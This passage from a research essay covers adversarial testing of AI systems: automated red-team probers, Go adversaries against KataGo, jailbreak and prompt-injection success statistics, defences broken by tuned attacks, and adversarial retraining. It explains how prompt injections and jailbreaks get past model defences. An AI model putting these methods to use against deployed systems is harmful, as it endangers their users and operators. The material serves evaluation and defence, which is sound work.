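The argument also works in reverse, from useful knowledge to transferable attacks, but it relies on several assumptions. The changes must be small enough that the outputs respond almost linearly, and the attacks must be the strongest possible. The first step is exact only if it includes every independent direction of attack, whereas α₁ and α₂ cover just the strongest one. The second step requires smooth functions and allows the inputs to differ somewhat between the two sides of the comparison. For attacks that go from source to target, the link may hold in only one direction, depending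 on how many outputs each model has. The theorem therefore supports a tendency, but it can't be used to predict a success rate for real networks and changes as large as 32.

Experiments support the tendency unevenly. In one, the team trained five classifiers on different mixtures of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10 and used them to attack a classifier of vehicles from STL-10. As the share of matching data rose from 0% to 100%, the accuracy after reuse rose from 45.0% to 81.8%, but α₁ rose only from 0.310 to 0.358. The reported correlation between α₁ and the loss after reuse was −0.06. A classifier trained only on animals was nearly as good a source of attacks on vehicles as one trained on vehicles. This is better evidence than the X-ray test that some weaknesses do not depend on labels. However, both datasets contain everyday photographs, so the result isn't evidence about distant domains.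 A random change would also give an α₁ above zero.

The experiment with text had the opposite result. Five classifiers started from the same pretrained language model, BERT, and then learned different tasks. Attacks built on a film-review classifier had 74% of their possible effect on another film-review classifier, but only 3% on a fake-news detector. The fake-news model was still useful for film reviews, with an accuracy of 84.1% after reuse, compared with 89.3% for the other film-review model. Shared pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee that attacks will transfer. It probably contributed to transfer in the image studies, but nobody has isolated its effect. A tester should measure transfer on a few models with known histories before relying on it.

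### Language probers and goals they never practised

Two language models almost never have separate training domains, since both are trained on enormous amounts of text. Researchers can still make the prober's goals at the test different from its goals in training. GPT-Red's test used new scenarios, but the attack was still prompt injection. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (NVIDIA, April 2026) separates the goals further by having the prober pursue kinds of failure that were absent from its training.

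The goals came from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models, and were divided into a training set and a final test set. The test goals were deliberately chosen to be rare or missing in the data used to train safety classifiers. A large language model turned each goal into examples and a scoring guide, and during training a judge used the guide to reward the prober. An unreadable attempt earned the least, a readable but unsuccessful one slightly more, and a successful one the most.

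The final test used 29,400 prompts, and garak's own detectors identified the successful attacks. Those detectors weren't used in training, so the prober's improvement over the untrained Qwen3-8B can't have come just from learning to exploit the judge used in training. Both versions received the same detailed instructions, so the training must have caused the improvement.

The separation is still much narrower than "out of domain" suggests. One of the two test targets was Qwen3-8B, the model the prober started from. The other, Google's Gemma 3, came from a different developer, but the researchers had used both targets to choose which version of the prober to keep. The prober also received a plain description of each new goal, with examples. It probably learned general ways to overcome a model's reluctance, while the description supplied the knowledge specific to each goal. That skill is useful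 to a tester who can describe what a failure would look like, but the results don't show that the prober could discover a kind of failure nobody had described.

### Probing across input types

When the prober and the target take different kinds of input, something has to translate between them. For example, a language model testing a robot arm that clears tables can't produce the camera images and joint readings that the arm's controller uses. But it can describe a table with a glass half hidden behind a box, and a simulator can build the scene, run the arm and record whether the glass fell. The driving tests in which language models wrote traffic scenarios worked in much the same way.

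The language model's general knowledge of glasses, boxes and untidy tables lets it suggest situations that a random search would rarely reach. But the translation limits which failures it can find. If the simulator has no wet surfaces, the tests will never reveal that the arm drops wet glasses. The tester also has to rule out scenes in which no arm could succeed, as with unavoidable crashes in the driving tests. If the arm follows written instructions through a pretrained language model, the prober and target do share a training domain, and some failures may come from misread sentences rather than from movement.

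A prober can succeed even with no relevant knowledge. The prober that found near-collisions under ACAS X only chose random seeds and had no training in flying, radar or collisions. It made up for this with feedback from the simulator on how close the aircraft had come on every flight.

### What a foreign prober can find without feedback

The image probers had no such feedback, which limits the kind of failure they can find. A prober trained on paintings can't determine whether a house-number classifier has read a number correctly. It can only make changes that are too small to affect the right answer but might still change the classifier's answer. This tests whether the target is stable under small disturbances, and the results on birds and cars suggest that instability is a common fault. But the test can miss a target that is stable and applies the wrong rule.

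Imagine two house-number classifiers that are identical except that one reads every 7 with a bar through it as a 4. A prober trained in a different domain that gets no feedback from either classifier will send both the same images. Its training data contained no barred 7s, and the textures it adds to images won't produce one. It may fool both classifiers on many images without revealing the difference between them.

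If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the fault, a prober that makes 1,000 attempts will still miss it about 90% of the time. A classifier without the fault would always pass, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the fault is absent. The tester usually can't estimate the chance per attempt either, because that would require knowing which faults to expect. A prober trained in the target's domain can also miss faults, but the tester then has some reason to think that its attempts cover the relevant situations.

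### What a little feedback restores

Feedback makes a large difference, even if it only shows whether an attempt worked. Nakka and Alahi tried their 40 probers on each image in a fixed order and counted a success if any attempt changed the answer. The average accuracy of the nine classifiers fell from 40.9% after one attempt to 18.0% after ten and 12.4% after 40. The probers didn't learn anything from the target; the tester only found out which ready-made patterns worked on which image. This largely avoids the problem, noted by Katzir and Elovici, that nobody can predict which altered images will transfer.

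Trying more patterns has diminishing returns because the attempts tend to fail on the same images. If each of ten attempts had independently left 41% of answers correct, almost none would have stayed correct after all ten. Results also varied widely between targets. After ten attempts, an aircraft classifier built on ResNet-50 was still right on 3.5% of images, while a car classifier built on SE-ResNet101 was right on 40.1%.

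To go beyond ready-made patterns, the prober has to use the feedback to design its next attempt, as the aircraft prober did. Its search then adapts to the target's domain, so it matters less with each attempt that the two systems were trained in different domains. The Go prober is the extreme case because it learned the game by playing against KataGo.

A prober still cannot find the barred 7 just by knowing that an answer changed. The tester must also let it make larger changes, such as drawing new digits, and give it the correct answer for each one. A prober trained on paintings cannot learn those answers from more practice on paintings. In Go, the rules determine the correct answer, and for aircraft, the distance between them does. For a house-number classifier, a person could label a few hundred unusual digits, or a program could draw digits with known values.

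## What a found failure shows, and what finding none shows

If a house-number classifier reads a barred 7 as a 4, that picture proves that the classifier has a fault and that a tester with a certain level of access and budget can find it. But the picture isn't evidence of how many real house numbers the classifier misreads, because the tester searched for one that would fool it. To estimate that number, the tester would also have to know how common barred 7s are, just as the driving tests needed the natural probability of each manoeuvre.

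A test that finds no failure is harder to interpret, because a poor prober can miss a large weakness.

### Controls that make a failure count

Four checks make a reported failure much more convincing:

- Make random or untrained attempts with the same budget as the prober, and record how often they succeed.
- Test the target against a normal opponent, or on ordinary inputs.
- Confirm that people can handle the input that defeated the target.
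- Repeat the failure on fresh samples that played no part in finding it.

Simple baselines can do surprisingly well. Random opponents won up to half of the robots' penalty shootouts, and one of Wang and colleagues' hand-written Go strategies won almost half its games as white against the unpatched KataGo. None of their scripts worked well against the patched version, but the cyclic prober beat it every time when it played without search, so the prober had learned something that the scripts lacked.

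The baseline also needs as many attempts as the prober gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study of 17 jailbreak methods. The study had given each method about 50 tries per harmful request but sent the plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each to one of the targets, Llama 2 7B, with settings that made its replies vary a lot. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the methods seem to have done worse than repeating the plain request.

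A normal opponent shows how much of the failure the prober caused, as the ordinary blocker did for the robot runner.

The human check rules out tasks that nobody could manage, such as avoiding an unavoidable crash. It also catches good answers that were counted as failures. The jailbreak study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, but some were innocent questions, such as how to use a dating app. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

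Fresh samples correct for luck in the search. Suppose a tester trains 20 probers that each have a true win rate of 50%, plays 50 games with each and keeps the best. On average, that prober will have won about 63% of its games, but it will win only about 50% of new ones. Language models add more chance because their replies vary even when the prompt stays the same. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if all of k fresh tries work. An attack that works with probability p passes this test with probability p^k, so with ten tries, an attack that works 90% of the time passes 35% of the time, and one that works half the time almost never passes. This test measures reliability well, but it would be the wrong rule for a failure that does serious harm even once.

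### Zero wins in 50 games

If a prober fails in all of n independent attempts, its true success rate p is probably low, but it need not be zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8%.

KataGo's developer added cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. Wang and colleagues then ran their old cyclic prober against a version of KataGo from May 2023. The prober won 0 of 50 games when KataGo searched 32 positions per move and 0 of 400 when it searched 1,600, which lowers the upper bound on the prober's win rate to 0.75%. The team then trained the prober further against the updated networks. It went on to beat the same May 2023 network in 188 of 400 games (47%), still by capturing loops, even though the network was searching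 4,096 positions per move.

The 5.8% bound was a valid upper limit on how often the old prober would win if it kept playing under the same conditions. Another 10,000 games with the old prober would have made the bound much tighter but no more relevant to a new prober. The passing exploit was an earlier and starker example. The passing prober lost 1,000 straight games to the patched KataGo, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its win rate, but the next prober won all 1,048 of its games against that version.

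The later case had one warning sign. The old prober still won 118 of 2,000 games when the May 2023 network played without search. The weakness was evidently still there, and search kept that prober from exposing it. Testers can look for such signs by deliberately weakening the target.

The retrained prober needed an extra 1,154.9 days of training on a V100 chip to get its wins, about half as much as the original prober had needed. The result proves that someone with that much computing and access to KataGo's network could find the weakness, but not that someone with a tenth of the computing could have.

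Bounds like these are more useful when the inputs come from a fixed source. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on a set of test prompts shows. The table uses 520 prompts because that is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
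|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A test that finds no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. Even for common failures, the evidence applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' queries. This difference may be acceptable in a test of deliberate attacks, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

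For a trained prober, Kaur replaces the failure rate with two other quantities. Let q₁ be the chance that the whole search finds a failure if the target has a serious weakness, and q₀ the chance that it reports one if the target is acceptable. A clean result multiplies the odds of a serious weakness by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

A clean result can be weak evidence even when the prober has a high success rate on weak systems. Suppose the prober reports a failure in 90% of systems with a serious weakness (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of systems without one (q₀ = 0.1). If the tester starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a serious weakness, a clean result divides the odds by nine and lowers that probability to 10%. If q₀ is instead 0.85, because the prober finds something to report in nearly every system, a clean result lowers it only to 40%.

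The tester can estimate q₁ with a *positive control*, which means running the same search on a system with a known weakness. Few developers publish the result of such a check, and the result can mislead. The old Go prober would have passed easily, since it had beaten an earlier KataGo in 97% of games. But the new KataGo had trained on positions from the prober's games, so the prober's chance of finding what remained of the weakness was far lower than the control would have suggested.

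### Attempts and scenarios

As in the comparison of GPT-Red with people, the share of scenarios with at least one success rises with the number of attempts, even if the success rate per attempt stays the same. If each attempt independently has a 0.05% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 10,000.

A developer could truthfully report any of these three figures for the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a newer jailbreak method scored 89% with 392 replies allowed per request, and an older one scored 31% with one reply allowed. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once, so the comparison gives little reason to think that the newer method is better.

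In practice, repeated attempts can succeed less often than a simple calculation predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100.

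The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average rate per attempt is 5%, but even a million attempts will succeed in only half of the scenarios. Attempts succeed early in the easy scenarios, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by letting the success probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have never worked then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is smaller if more requests are nearly impossible. For Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken cases fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56.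 If another tenfold increase in attempts had the same effect, about 21% would remain unbroken after 1,000. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but the formula for independent attempts would leave essentially no cases unbroken.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this variation when they made a model's replies more random. The average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose because fewer requests had almost no chance of working.

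Attempts also influence one another when the prober reads the target's replies, because it can learn from them and become more likely to succeed. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, however many messages it contains, and a second trial must start with nothing carried over. Prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so a large test that reuses templates is less informative than its size suggests. The formula that reduced nine correlated judges to 2.2 independent votes applies here too. With groups of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

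The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%, provided that new scenarios resemble the tested ones and attackers resemble the testers. VentureBeat reports that an earlier test in this series, of Opus 4.8, made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. Attempts in the same environment are too closely related to count as independent, so a clean result with that design would not justify the 0.23% bound calculated from 0 successes in 1,290 attempts.

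Finding no failures in one setting doesn't show that there are none in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

### Weak attacks that flatter a defence

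Tests of defences have repeatedly gone wrong because the attack was too weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that other researchers had quickly refuted most published defences for image classifiers.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a precise account of the problem. A classifier's true adversarial risk is its average loss when every image receives the worst change within the allowed limit. Nobody can compute this for a large network, so a tester measures the loss on the changes that a particular attack finds. Uesato and colleagues call the difference *obscurity*:

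obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured with this attack.

As with exploitability, the measured figure can be lower than the true one but never higher. A defence can therefore improve its score either by removing failures or by making them harder for that attack to find.

Uesato and colleagues retested five defences, using the same limits on how far each image could change.

| Defence | Accuracy under the original kind of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
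|---|---|---|
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 75% | Under 10% |
| Cleaning images with a denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | Under 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Training on attacked images | 47% | About 47% |

JPEG compression can hide failures from a tester because most attacks follow the gradient, and compression includes a rounding step that has no useful gradient. The original testers therefore built their attacks on the undefended classifier and hoped they would also work on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the input in opposite directions and comparing the outputs of the complete, defended system. The denoising network had a usable gradient, so no estimate was needed, but its developers had tested it only with attacks built on the undefended classifier.

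They also tested a detector that flags images to which a generative model assigns low probability. It caught 99.7% of ordinary attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of normal images. When they modified the attack to also make its images score as probable, the detector caught none of them.

Training on attacked images held up against the new method, which succeeded on only 0.2% of the images where the old one had failed. This doesn't prove that the remaining 47% are safe, but it is much better evidence than one search alone would give, because two quite different searches reached nearly the same limit.

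The same thing happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 defences, and for most of these the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team chose and tuned an attack for each defence and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that rely on careful prompting had let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed set, but let through over 95% of attacks tuned to them. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters failed 71% of the time.

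Probers did better with information about how the defence worked, but they didn't always need it. One defence failed 76% of the time against a prober with no information about it and 95% of the time against one given its design. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a public contest collectively succeeded in all of them. The contest had an advantage in the number and variety of its participants.

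Nasr and colleagues checked every success by hand to make sure that the attack hadn't merely exploited the scoring system. Their figures don't provide a ranking of the defences, because they tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. They also deliberately allowed the attacks a lot of computing power. The results are therefore evidence that the defences can be broken, but not that this takes little computing power, and the filters may still stop careless attackers.

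NIST reports a similar result for a whole model. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when government testers developed new ones for it. A developer who reuses old attacks may mainly be measuring whether the new model has learned to recognise them.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

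A company's model may answer billions of queries, while a test covers perhaps a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at the larger scale by getting more information from each test query. A query that gets a safe reply once may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one another time. They measure that chance for every test query, then use the highest values to predict how high the chance will get among many more queries.

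Let p be the chance of a harmful reply to the most dangerous of n queries. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

ln(−ln p) = A − B ln n,

where A and B are constants that come from fitting a straight line to the ten most dangerous test queries. In practice, each tenfold increase in n multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 a chance of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, and for 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60. A test in which every reply was safe can therefore still give warning of trouble.

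Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tested, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

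Most of these tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't adapt, but real attackers may change their approach after every refusal. The forecasts also assume that the straight line continues beyond the data. That line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope considerably. The longest forecasts Jones and colleagues could check covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

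*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates to find the chance that at least one new query will have a risk above some danger level. If 1 in 10,000 queries exceeds that level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 new queries will. This calculation also assumes that the new queries are drawn independently from the tested source.

Forecasting and probing therefore complement each other. A forecast estimates how soon ordinary use, or a known kind of attack, will produce a failure. A prober may find a failure so unusual that it would never come up in ordinary use, or one that a forecast would miss because no test query came close to it. A forecast based on the old Go prober's games could not have predicted what further training would do.

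### What a report of such a test must state

Published results often leave out information readers need to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one measure of harmful replies reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That was Anthropic's report that Claude 2 had failed on 4 of 328 prompts. Even this figure is ambiguous, because the company sampled five replies per prompt. A reader can't work out how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which matters because users receive individual replies.

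What a test result shows depends on why the testing stopped as well as on the counts. Wang and colleagues stopped retraining the Go prober because of a conference deadline, while its win rate was still rising, so more training would probably have raised the rate above 47%. A tester can also get a result with no failures by choosing when to stop. A prober with a true win rate of 5% has an 8% chance of losing every game in a batch of 50. If the tester runs ten such batches, the chance that the prober loses every game in at least one of them rises to 55%, and reporting only that batch would make the target look much safer than it is.

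A useful report therefore states:

- *Access:* what the prober could see and change, both in training and in the final test, and whether it knew about the target's defences.
- *Compute:* how much computing power went into training the prober and into each attack, preferably compared with the target's own training.
- *Attempts:* the exact numbers of successes, attempts and scenarios, how many tries each scenario allowed, and whether the prober learned between them.
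- *Controls:* the results of the four checks above, the judge's error rate on this target, and, if the prober found nothing, how it did against a system with a known weakness.
- *Stopping rule:* when the tester planned to stop, why the search actually ended, and how many other probers or runs the report leaves out.
- *Domain overlap:* which data, pretraining, starting weights and tasks the prober, the target and any stand-in or judge have in common, including any overlap that the tester suspects but can't confirm.

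## Retraining the target and testing it again

A developer who finds a failure can train the target not to repeat it. The developer collects many examples of the failure, mixes them into the target's normal training, and checks afterwards that the target still does its ordinary job. Finally, the developer trains a new prober that wasn't used in the repair. Without it, the developer can't tell whether the weakness is gone or remains in a form the old prober can't find.

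The mixture matters because a network can lose old skills while it learns new ones, a problem known as *forgetting*. If m is the share of training spent on the failures, the target learns to minimise

m × (error on the failures) + (1 − m) × (error on ordinary tasks).

Training with m set to 1 does nothing to preserve the target's performance on ordinary tasks, but if m is very small, the target may train on the failures too rarely to learn from them. Developers have tried values from 1 down to less than 0.001.

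### A repaired robot

Gleave and colleagues retrained the simulated runner that kept falling over in front of the prober, a contorted blocker. When they retrained it against only the prober, the prober's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. They retrained another copy against both blockers, picking one at random for each game. This copy did about as well against the prober and kept much more of its ability to get past the ordinary blocker, although the ordinary blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

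The original runner may have relied on information about its opponent that helps against a normal blocker but is easy to manipulate, like the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in images. If so, a runner that stops relying on this information will be safer against the prober and slightly worse at its normal job.

The team then trained new probers against both repaired runners, and the new probers won at least as often as the first prober had. They also beat the original runner, so the repair hadn't created the weakness they used. However, they won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first prober had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, because the repair seemed to protect against attacks that only confuse the runner. They proposed repeating the repair on a larger scale, with a growing and more varied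 group of opponents.

### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested repeated repair and two other defences on Go programs. Go should favour the defender because the programs play far better than people, a prober can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to avoid the cyclic trap. They counted a defence as successful if the program stopped making blunders that a person would avoid, or if training a winning prober took a lot of compute. They also tested whether extra search helped the program overcome its weaknesses.

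#### Studying known positions

KataGo's developer had already used the simplest defence. From December 2022, the developer started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic trap, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other versions of the trap. KataGo plays both sides of these games, so it can learn how the trap works without a prober during training.

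The original cyclic prober stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues soon retrained it to beat a KataGo network from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues tested networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained more than twice as much on such positions. Further training again raised the prober's win rate from 0% to up to 92%, with 8% of the compute used for the defence. The retrained prober still won 65% of games when the December 2023 network searched 4,096 positions per move.

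In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the team's new probers to its training. The team responded with another prober, which builds a larger and more elongated loop. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move. That was the newest network in the study. KataGo's training has continued, so later versions may do better.

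The team also trained a prober starting from a much earlier version of the original, one that had not yet learned to use loops. This prober found a different attack, which the team calls the "gift" attack. KataGo unnecessarily lets the prober capture two stones, then needs to take one back. The rules forbid a move that would repeat an earlier board position, so KataGo can't recapture, and some of the prober's stones that had seemed dead come back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

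The gift prober won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The team considers KataGo superhuman at just 64. Training the prober took about 6% as much compute as training that network. It did worse than the cyclic probers against deeper search, but a developer who had retested KataGo only with cyclic probers would have missed this weakness.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

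For their own repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the target and training the prober for nine rounds. In each round, the target played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest prober and the rest against itself. The prober then trained against the repaired target. This method used a far larger share of hostile games than KataGo's own training and required no handwritten positions.

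The repairs looked successful within the loop. When searching 256 positions per move, each new target soon won more than 95% of its games against the prober it had trained on. It also kept beating the earlier probers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely won every game, even though the probers played badly by ordinary standards.

The ninth prober then won up to 90% of its games against the final target, and 42% when the target searched 65,536 positions per move. This prober had learned from all the earlier rounds, so the team also trained another that had never played against the intermediate targets. It started from the same early point as the gift prober.

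| Target's positions per move | Fresh prober's win rate |
|---|---|
| 512 | 81% |
| 4,096 | 4% |

The fresh prober used less than 5% as much compute as the target and again produced loops. With little search, the repaired target seems to have been no harder to beat than the original KataGo. After 500 days of training on a V100 chip, the fresh prober was winning more than 60% of games at 256 positions per move. This was less training time than the original prober had needed to learn to beat the unrepaired network.

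Deeper search made the retrained target harder to beat. Once the original prober could beat KataGo at low search, it had quickly learned to win at higher settings. The fresh prober stopped improving when the target searched 4,096 positions per move, after 1,401 V100 GPU-days of training. Another prober, trained from a later starting point, also failed at high search.

The loops differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but a person can handle them all in much the same way. The target apparently learned each version largely separately, without learning the general idea of a loop, so it remained vulnerable to the next version.

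#### A different network

KataGo and several other programs with this weakness use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group of stones is safe by a local method that fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a transformer. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

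After the team retrained a cyclic prober against the transformer, the prober won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Even the original prober won 2.5% at 512. The transformer had no special training against loops, so this experiment is better evidence of what causes the weakness than of how to repair it. Convolution can't be the whole cause. The team suspects self-play, because a program that only meets opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never lose a game for misjudging a loop. A much deeper transformer might still avoid the problem.

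### Borrowing attacks from other models

In the Go experiment, each repair dealt mainly with one prober. An older defence draws its attacks from several separately trained models. Tramèr and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018).

A common way to harden a classifier at the time was to alter its training images in one large step along its own gradient, then train it to classify the altered images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues found that a classifier could do well in this training without becoming robust. Its loss became so uneven around each image that a single step along the gradient no longer produced a damaging change. The classifier resisted one-step attacks computed from its own gradient but remained vulnerable to attacks computed on another model. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, training had increased obscurity more than it had reduced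 the true risk.

Ensemble adversarial training adds images altered to fool other classifiers, whose weights are frozen, to a classifier's training data. The classifier in training can't weaken those attacks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify the images correctly. This made it much more resistant to the attacks of the time that were transferred from other models, and one network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences.

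Later black-box attacks transferred to many more models and reduced the accuracy of these networks, as Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge in a revised version of their paper. Their method had removed one way for a classifier to look robust without being so, but it had prepared the networks mainly for simple attacks from a few other models.

### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used the same basic cycle for GPT-5.6. It added GPT-Red's prompt injections to the model's normal training, then tested the result in several ways.

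Some of these tests used *direct* injections, in which a user's message is meant to override instructions from the developer or the system. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. On the hardest direct-injection benchmark, it failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier.

Even when the average failure rate is 0.05%, one class of attack can succeed far more often. One benchmark consisted of attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, collected from a prober that specialised in them. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6's 4.1% failure rate is still about 80 times the average for GPT-Red's direct injections.

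Wallace and colleagues tried to measure how well retraining protected GPT-5.6 against unfamiliar *indirect* injections, which arrive through webpages, files and tools. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often each had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area and left coding agents out of this training. The retrained GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the group.

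This is better evidence of general resistance than the result on direct injections, because the test attacks or tasks were missing from training. However, close to half of the attacks in the hardest group still worked. This share may overstate the target's weakness, because the researchers chose some attacks for their strength and a few test cases have unclear answers.

GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's copy of the prompt-injection contest. This rate isn't directly comparable with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, which is the share of scenarios it won, not attempts. After reviewers corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had also resisted every human attack saved from the original contest. But the human attackers had written those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

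#### Did the repair carry over?

A target can also look robust because it refuses too much. OpenAI says it tested for this *over-refusal* with specially designed tasks, and that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected. It gives no figures, so readers can't judge how small a loss the tests could have detected.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, states that GPT-5.6 Sol, a later version of the model, scored 100% against known injections in tools such as connected email accounts. However, GPT-5.5 Instant had also scored 100%, and GPT-5.3 Instant had scored 99.8%, so the test was too easy to reveal any improvement.

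In the same report, GPT-5.6 resisted jailbreaks only about as well as its recent predecessors. GPT-Red had been trained less on jailbreaks than on injections, and its attacks apparently did little to protect GPT-5.6 against jailbreaks. OpenAI calls the jailbreak results provisional. It ran these tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, whereas Wallace and colleagues used roughly the equivalent of high reasoning.

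GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks when GPT-Red was used to test it, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. GPT-Red's low success rate is therefore more like the old Go prober's losses than like a result from a newly trained prober.

OpenAI's work on jailbreaks comes closer to the full cycle. OpenAI says outside testers took part and it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a fix and tests again. This work doesn't fill the gap for prompt injections, where OpenAI reports the largest gains.

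### Co-trained language models

The balance between safety and ordinary usefulness matters throughout co-training. Liu and colleagues measured it in Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and target. They compared co-training with training on a fixed set of attacks, then repeated both with added examples of normal conversation that the model had written before safety training began. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B on disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that look suspicious.

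| Safety training | Harmful requests that worked | Harmless requests answered | Chat win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Fixed attacks and conversation | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Co-training | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Co-training and conversation | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

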